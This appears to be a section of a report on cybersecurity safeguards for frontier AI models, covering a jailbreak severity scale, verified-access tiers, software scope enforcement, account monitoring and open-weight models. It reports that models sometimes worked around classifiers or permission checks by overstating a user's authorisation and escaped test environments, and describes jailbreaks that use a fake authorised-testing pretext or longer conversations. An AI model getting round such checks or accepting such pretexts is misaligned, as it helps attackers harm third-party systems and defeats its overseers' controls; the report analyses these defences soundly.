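Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers one technique the classifier was trained to block. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new descriptions of the same work, and attackers can keep rewording their requests.

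The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic said that some of these tasks would go to Opus 4.8 for now. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had warned about this effect on defenders. She had also written that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, but if Anthropic's figure is accurate, the classifier did block the reported technique.

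She points out that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos, so those most in need of help will get the weaker model. A small company without a security team may depend on a coding agent to find its bugs and is unlikely to apply for special access to fix one.

Moussouris also expects other US developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid coming under export controls themselves. They have reason to, because a developer that blocks too little could lose its product overnight, which is worse than customer complaints about blocking too much. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

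### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks would rate CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack copied from common tutorials would rate CJS-0.

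Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. Anthropic hasn't rated the testing pretext in the examples Mitchell describes, so the placement below is only an illustration based on the documented attacks.

*Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. The highest score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence estimated that one operator in the GTG-1002 campaign did the work of about ten people, which would suggest a high score if the pretext unlocked that help. The case of the novice who breached 14 companies would probably support a lower score, despite the harm to his victims, because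 helping only beginners counts for less on this axis.

*Breadth* is the number of targets and offensive tasks a technique works for. A jailbreak that works for only one vulnerability scores zero. The pretext would score high, since the novice used the same red team story for scanning, exploitation and data theft.

*Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It concerns skill at prompting models, not the hacking skill covered by capability gain. The novice only had to repeat that the exercise was authorised, which again suggests a high score. The Mexican case would probably score somewhat lower, because the attacker had to change approach and write detailed instructions.

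*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. The pretext would get the full score, because news reports have described it many times and most people could think of it on their own.

The pretext's overall rating therefore depends mostly on capability gain. If that score is zero, assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. On Fable 5, a bare claim of authorised testing should trigger the classifiers, and the user should get only Opus 4.8, so there might be no jailbreak of Fable 5 to rate. The same claim could rate much higher on a model without such classifiers.

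Capability gain also falls over time as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner can detect it. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means the pretext's rating would fall as rival models became equally helpful to attackers, even if the number of victims rose.

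The scale also builds in Anthropic's main argument from June. If every other model could have produced what Amazon's researchers obtained, the capability gain was zero, and assessors would rate the report CJS-0 unless they chose to raise it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost its newest model for more than two weeks. The rule is still reasonable, and the involvement of Amazon and several competitors should make it harder for Anthropic to shape the final version around its own case.

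### Later Claude models and OpenAI's classifiers

Anthropic soon allowed much of the disputed work. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues, but Claude Opus 5, released six weeks after the export controls began, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic allowed the same in Fable 5.1 in September. It designed Fable 5.1's other safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, so they would still block penetration testing.

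This seems a better place for the boundary. Reading source code is a common defensive task and doesn't by itself touch anyone else's system, while an agent that attacks a live server can do harm immediately. The change gives up some protection, because attackers can use a flaw found in open-source code against anyone who runs it.

Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. Even so, Anthropic reports that it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, before the July classifier added more. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a further large drop in cybersecurity blocks, but penetration testing was still blocked.

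The classifiers may matter more for Fable 5.1 than they did for Fable 5. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, so a user who gets past the classifiers may find it easier to deceive. In fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

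OpenAI also blocks some cybersecurity requests outside the model. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's systems blocked some questions asked directly but let the same ones through at the end of a longer conversation. As with Amazon's request to fix code, the way a user approached the task affected whether the safeguards caught it. These results can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, because OpenAI may have set its classifiers differently. A fair comparison of Astra with Fable 5.1 would give both models the same tasks, described in several ways, and count the attacks that got through and the honest requests that were blocked.

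## Verified users, limited tools and account monitoring

Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing because Anthropic can't tell from a request whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a programme that lets security firms use other Claude models for this work once they have proved who they are. OpenAI has a similar programme. Both offer verified access, meaning wider permissions for users whose identity and work the provider has checked. The provider checks them before any conversation with the model, so a cover story told to the model can't influence the result.

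Two other defences work outside the conversation. The software that runs an agent can stop it from reaching systems outside the scope of a test, and the provider can look for signs of an attack across all of an account's activity.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now governs a wider programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who find and fix flaws, study malware or respond to intrusions. Daybreak Red covers exploit development and red teaming, and gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*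 (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on the leading models, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to expand the programme.

Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid account and a hardware security key, a small device that proves its holder is present at login. Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned work. All users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. By November, OpenAI was saying that "thousands" of security professionals took part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

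The two tiers had very different effects in August, when OpenAI tested how often its models would complete requests for advanced attack techniques. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Blue access it completed only 2.0%, because Blue removes the external safeguards that screen requests but leaves the model's refusal training in place. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for Red users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. An earlier cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

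OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, so outsiders can't check how realistic the requests were. In one example OpenAI published with the results, the user requests a tool to bypass a Mac's protection for stored passwords and doesn't claim to have permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol refused even with Blue access. Red users apparently don't need a testing pretext, so a Red account is more useful to an attacker than a good cover story.

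### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic initially chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest cyber model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access on 7 April for 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find flaws in their systems and carry out penetration tests. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That made about 200 in total.

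A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The table, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), shows the merged programme's three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target review time |
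|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | The same work on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None set |

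Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. If each of the about 200 members filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have this access, though the real number is probably lower.

Individuals prove their identity with a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access can also show evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, which rules out much of the evidence an attacker could quickly fabricate.

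Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Writing the ransom notes in the GTG-2002 case would therefore have broken the rules even on a fully approved account.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked an ordinary account at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate without any safeguards.

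This is good evidence that the tiers unlock what Anthropic intends. It also shows how much depends on choosing the right customers, since the safeguards did nothing to slow these attacks once the account had Red Team Access. The test doesn't measure how often a dishonest applicant would get that access.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A verified account is worth stealing, and checking its owner's identity does not stop a thief like the novice with the stolen Claude installation. A hardware key blocks a thief who has only the password, but it helps less against one who copies the login data a coding agent saves on its machine, because the real user has already logged in.

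Both companies try to make copied credentials less useful. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use only API keys that expire within seven days, and will stop allowing those too on 15 December 2026. Customers in the higher tiers have to turn API keys off in Anthropic's developer console. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers in November, and accepts requests to the model only from network addresses it has approved for each customer. These measures should prevent many thefts of access or limit how long the stolen access lasts, but they don't remove an intruder who already controls a computer inside an approved company.

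The checks confirm a person's identity and work but can't establish what they intend to do, so they may not stop an insider. The extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounty payments might have passed a check of his record as a researcher, if his claim was true.

For its higher tiers, Anthropic limits access to the testing team named in the application and requires the organisation to attest that it does background checks. Verification may also discourage misuse by insiders, who have more to lose than a criminal on an anonymous account because the provider knows their legal name or employer and can keep a record of their requests. The strength of this deterrent is unknown.

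An approved customer could also sell access. OpenAI prohibits resale and any use by outside customers, and Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves clients without separate approval. The companies can enforce these rules only if they notice that somebody else is using the account.

### Delays and exclusions

Independent testers can't get Red Team Access, however experienced they are. Anthropic lets bug bounty hunters use Defense Access for bounty work, but that tier stopped most of the attacks in its own test. A small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and evidence of recent client work. This excludes most one-person consultancies, although a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name can replace those requirements.

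Access also depends on an organisation's location and customers. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access, so a foreign company that wants it for testing its own country's power grid must pass a review that involves the US government.

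Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, although applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it in the meantime. OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. Attackers who lie to an ordinary model don't have to wait for approval, as the breach of the Mexican agencies showed.

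The companies have partly answered these complaints with money and products. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with local governments, community banks and nonprofits among the intended recipients. OpenAI also partnered with 16 large security providers, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) made that model available through its Claude Security product and promised to offer it through partners' tools. This lets a small company benefit from a strong model without vetting its own staff as penetration testers.

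This helps organisations that want to find flaws in their own systems. It helps independent testers much less, because they need to use the model directly and may now have to compete with large firms that can.

### A known tester and a permitted target

Neither programme proves that the owner of a particular system currently consents to an attack on it.

Anthropic comes closest to checking permission with in-house and government red teams, which must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But a team makes this promise once, when it applies, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see the permission for each later test. OpenAI similarly relies on legal attestations and approved-use rules. These promises matter if a dispute reaches court, but they don't stop an agent when a user enters the wrong target.

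Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's community forum shows that verifying a user's identity doesn't establish whether they have permission to attack a system. A perfect identity check would have correctly identified Hacktron's researchers as security professionals, but it wouldn't have revealed that Discourse, which owned the servers, hadn't agreed to the attack.

Anthropic's rules on client work narrow the gap somewhat. By default, a verified organisation may use its access only on its own code, products and infrastructure, or for bug bounty work under the bounty's rules. A provider could in principle compare targets with a list of systems the customer owns. A firm that tests other companies needs further approval for each service it offers, but that approval covers the service rather than each client, and a testing service may take on a new client every week.

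To close the gap, the owner would have to name the targets in the permission, and a system would have to check each of the agent's actions against it. Ordinary software can do this check more reliably than a language model.

### How software can enforce scope

A language model can't send anything over a network by itself. It writes a command, and the program around it, called a harness, runs the command and returns the output. The harness can first check the target against a list of permitted addresses, and a firewall can separately block traffic to any other address. If a hospital's server isn't on the list, a scan won't reach it, even if the model accepts the claim that the hospital authorised the test.

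A firewall rule applies equally to every command, but instructions that state the scope can lose their influence on the agent. In Anthropic's replays of its test incidents, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber did better in OpenAI's own tests at respecting guardrails against out-of-scope work. That is useful too, but a persuasive story can still override learned behaviour.

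*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of several common tools for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in each call are allowed. If an agent with a refund tool named an attacker's account, the software would therefore pass the request on. The equivalent mistake in a penetration test would be to approve a scanner without limiting what it may scan.

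Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a gate between the model and its tools. For each proposed call, it checks that the operator has listed the tool and that restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list. It also checks that any payment is below a limit and that any action that shouldn't run twice carries an identifier to prevent repeats. It denies any call that fails a check or causes an error. The operator sets the rules, and the model can't change them.

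In one test, ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls designed to get past it. In another, a GLM-5.2 model received the reason for each denial and made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, all of which ScopeGate blocked. In a separate check, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a number", because the test for whether the amount exceeded the limit came out false. The 77 blocked attempts don't rule out a similar flaw, and the tests used simulated payments rather than penetration testing.

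Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, applies the idea directly to penetration testing and proposes a signed digital grant that names the client, the operator, the targets, the permitted actions and the dates. The harness should run an action only if the signature is valid, the grant is current and intended for that harness, nobody is reusing an old grant, and the grant covers both the target and the action. Nothing the agent reads or concludes during the test can widen the grant.

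Dos Santos tried this in a September 2026 version of NeuroSploit, an open-source harness he developed. It rejected a grant that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key, and it flagged an expired one. When a grant didn't cover a host in the local settings, NeuroSploit removed that host from the agent's scope. But when the main target was outside the grant, it scanned the target anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed.

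This failure is serious because the main purpose of the grant is to keep the agent away from such a target. NeuroSploit passed all 312 of its unit tests, including 27 on authorisation and scope, so those tests did not catch it. Dos Santos reported the gap himself and rated the feature as only partly complete. The trial's six cases also left out harder situations, such as a permitted website redirecting the agent to another company's server.

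### Who controls the list of targets

These designs mainly protect an honest operator from an agent that makes a mistake or follows instructions planted by someone else. With the testing pretext, the operator is the one lying, and an operator who runs their own harness can add the victim to the list or remove the check altogether. The GTG-1002 group built its own framework, so a scope check that users control would not have stopped it.

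OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments and to enforce scope with permission profiles, settings that limit what an agent can do. It also encourages them to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the agent takes them. Honest teams should follow this advice, but it doesn't constrain a customer who wants to attack a stranger's systems.

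To stop that customer, the target's owner would have to issue the grant, and the harness would have to run somewhere the customer can't alter it. NeuroSploit currently uses one secret key both to sign grants and to check them, so anyone able to check a grant could also forge one. Dos Santos recommends instead that the client sign with a private key and the harness check the signature with a public key, which can't create grants.

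Even then, someone would have to confirm that the key belongs to the system's owner, or an attacker could invent a client and sign on its behalf. A provider might ask the client to prove control of a web address, as companies that issue website certificates do. This would catch simple lies, but it would not have settled the Hacktron case, because Hacktron controlled its test forum while Discourse owned the server it ran on.

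Enforcing scope would also add work for honest testers, who would need a new signature each time a client added a system. And it can't stop someone from developing an exploit on a permitted machine and using it elsewhere, as Hacktron's researchers did.

Network limits can also be missing or fail, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises and when OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Enforcing scope in software is still better than stating it in a prompt, but operators have to test these limits regularly, especially when the agent they contain is good at finding flaws.

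### How account monitoring works

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many actions, which a scope check misses because it examines one action at a time. One session in which an agent tries some passwords may be an ordinary penetration test. Similar sessions against 30 unrelated organisations are much harder to explain that way, particularly if the account belongs to a company that said it would test only itself. Automated systems flag accounts that show such patterns, and people then investigate. Anthropic found GTG-1002 this way.

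Anthropic describes monitoring as one layer of its safeguards for Fable 5. It expected some jailbreaks to work, so it aimed to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to help do this. Customers in the verification programme must normally accept data retention and human review of automated flags. OpenAI added more monitoring with GPT-6 Cyber. It also made the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA.

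Human review is necessary because most flagged accounts may be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them belong to attackers. A system that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users would flag 90 attackers and 999 honest users. About 8% of the flagged accounts would be malicious, so banning them all automatically would mostly hurt honest users.

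Verified access could improve these odds. The provider can compare an account's activity with the work its owner described, and it has somebody to contact if the two don't match. But verified access also weakens some signals, because password attacks and exploit development are what an approved red team should be doing.

### The effect of a ban

Banning an account stops the attacker from using it and may interrupt an attack in progress. The investigation that leads to the ban can be more useful, since it may identify victims in time to warn them. It can also give the provider examples for training its safeguards and details to share with other companies.

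The effect on a determined attacker is harder to establish. GTG-1002 used many accounts, and attacks on Mexican organisations may have continued after Anthropic's bans. An attacker banned by one provider can still use another, and if the banned account was stolen, its real owner may have to deal with the ban.

A ban should be harder to get around in a verified programme. To regain Red Team Access, a banned user needs another organisation that can pass the checks, whereas the holder of an ordinary account may need only a new one. This advantage is plausible but unconfirmed, because the known cases all involve attackers outside such programmes.

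Bans can also come too late. An attack can succeed before anyone reviews the account, and banning the account does not undo the theft of data. Monitoring is therefore most useful against long campaigns and repeat offenders.

### Privacy and data retention

A penetration tester's conversations can contain a client's passwords, network plans and unfixed security flaws. Storing these conversations with an AI company gives attackers another place where they could steal that information, and the client may have forbidden the tester to share it. Anthropic acknowledges that its retention rule for Fable causes real problems with customers.

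Anthropic lets organisations that are exempt from data retention join the verification programme while keeping their exemption. This protects their clients but gives Anthropic much less to investigate. Anthropic plans to offer a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control while safeguards against misuse stay in place. OpenAI requires a feature called Private Safety Processing for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention.

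These systems could reduce the conflict if they let a provider detect an attack without routinely holding the client's secrets. How well they work will depend on what the provider can see after an alert, because a reviewer who sees only that an account looks suspicious may struggle to tell a red team from a real attacker.

### The open-weight objection

None of these defences applies to a model that an attacker runs privately. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Users can also train it to stop refusing requests. The developer has no account to verify or ban and no record of what the model did, and the attacker decides which systems it can access.

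Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Cisco Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored model after a refusal. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

The objection is strongest for simple attacks, because blocking a task that any free model can do gives little protection and still obstructs honest users. It is weaker for tasks only the best closed models can do. The novice's habit of stealing Claude installations may mean some attackers still prefer those models.

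Anthropic's main reply is that verified access gives defenders a head start. When it launched Project Glasswing, it predicted that similar abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. If defenders find and repair flaws first, attackers using a later open-weight model will have fewer to exploit.

There is some evidence that Glasswing partners are finding vulnerabilities. They reported at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from 33 survey reports, and ETV Bharat notes that organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's owner fixes it, and partners might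 have found some of these flaws with weaker models.

Smaller cases give clearer evidence of benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how EU cyber agencies reviewed 27 software projects using OpenAI models, accessed through Daybreak, and other models. Software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed.

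These results support giving more defenders access to strong models. They don't show that keeping unverified users from those models has reduced attacks. That is harder to measure, because an attacker who fails with one model may succeed with another, and the first provider would have no record of the successful attack. As open-weight models improve, providers will have less reason to restrict tasks that those models can do, and more reason to get fixes to defenders quickly.
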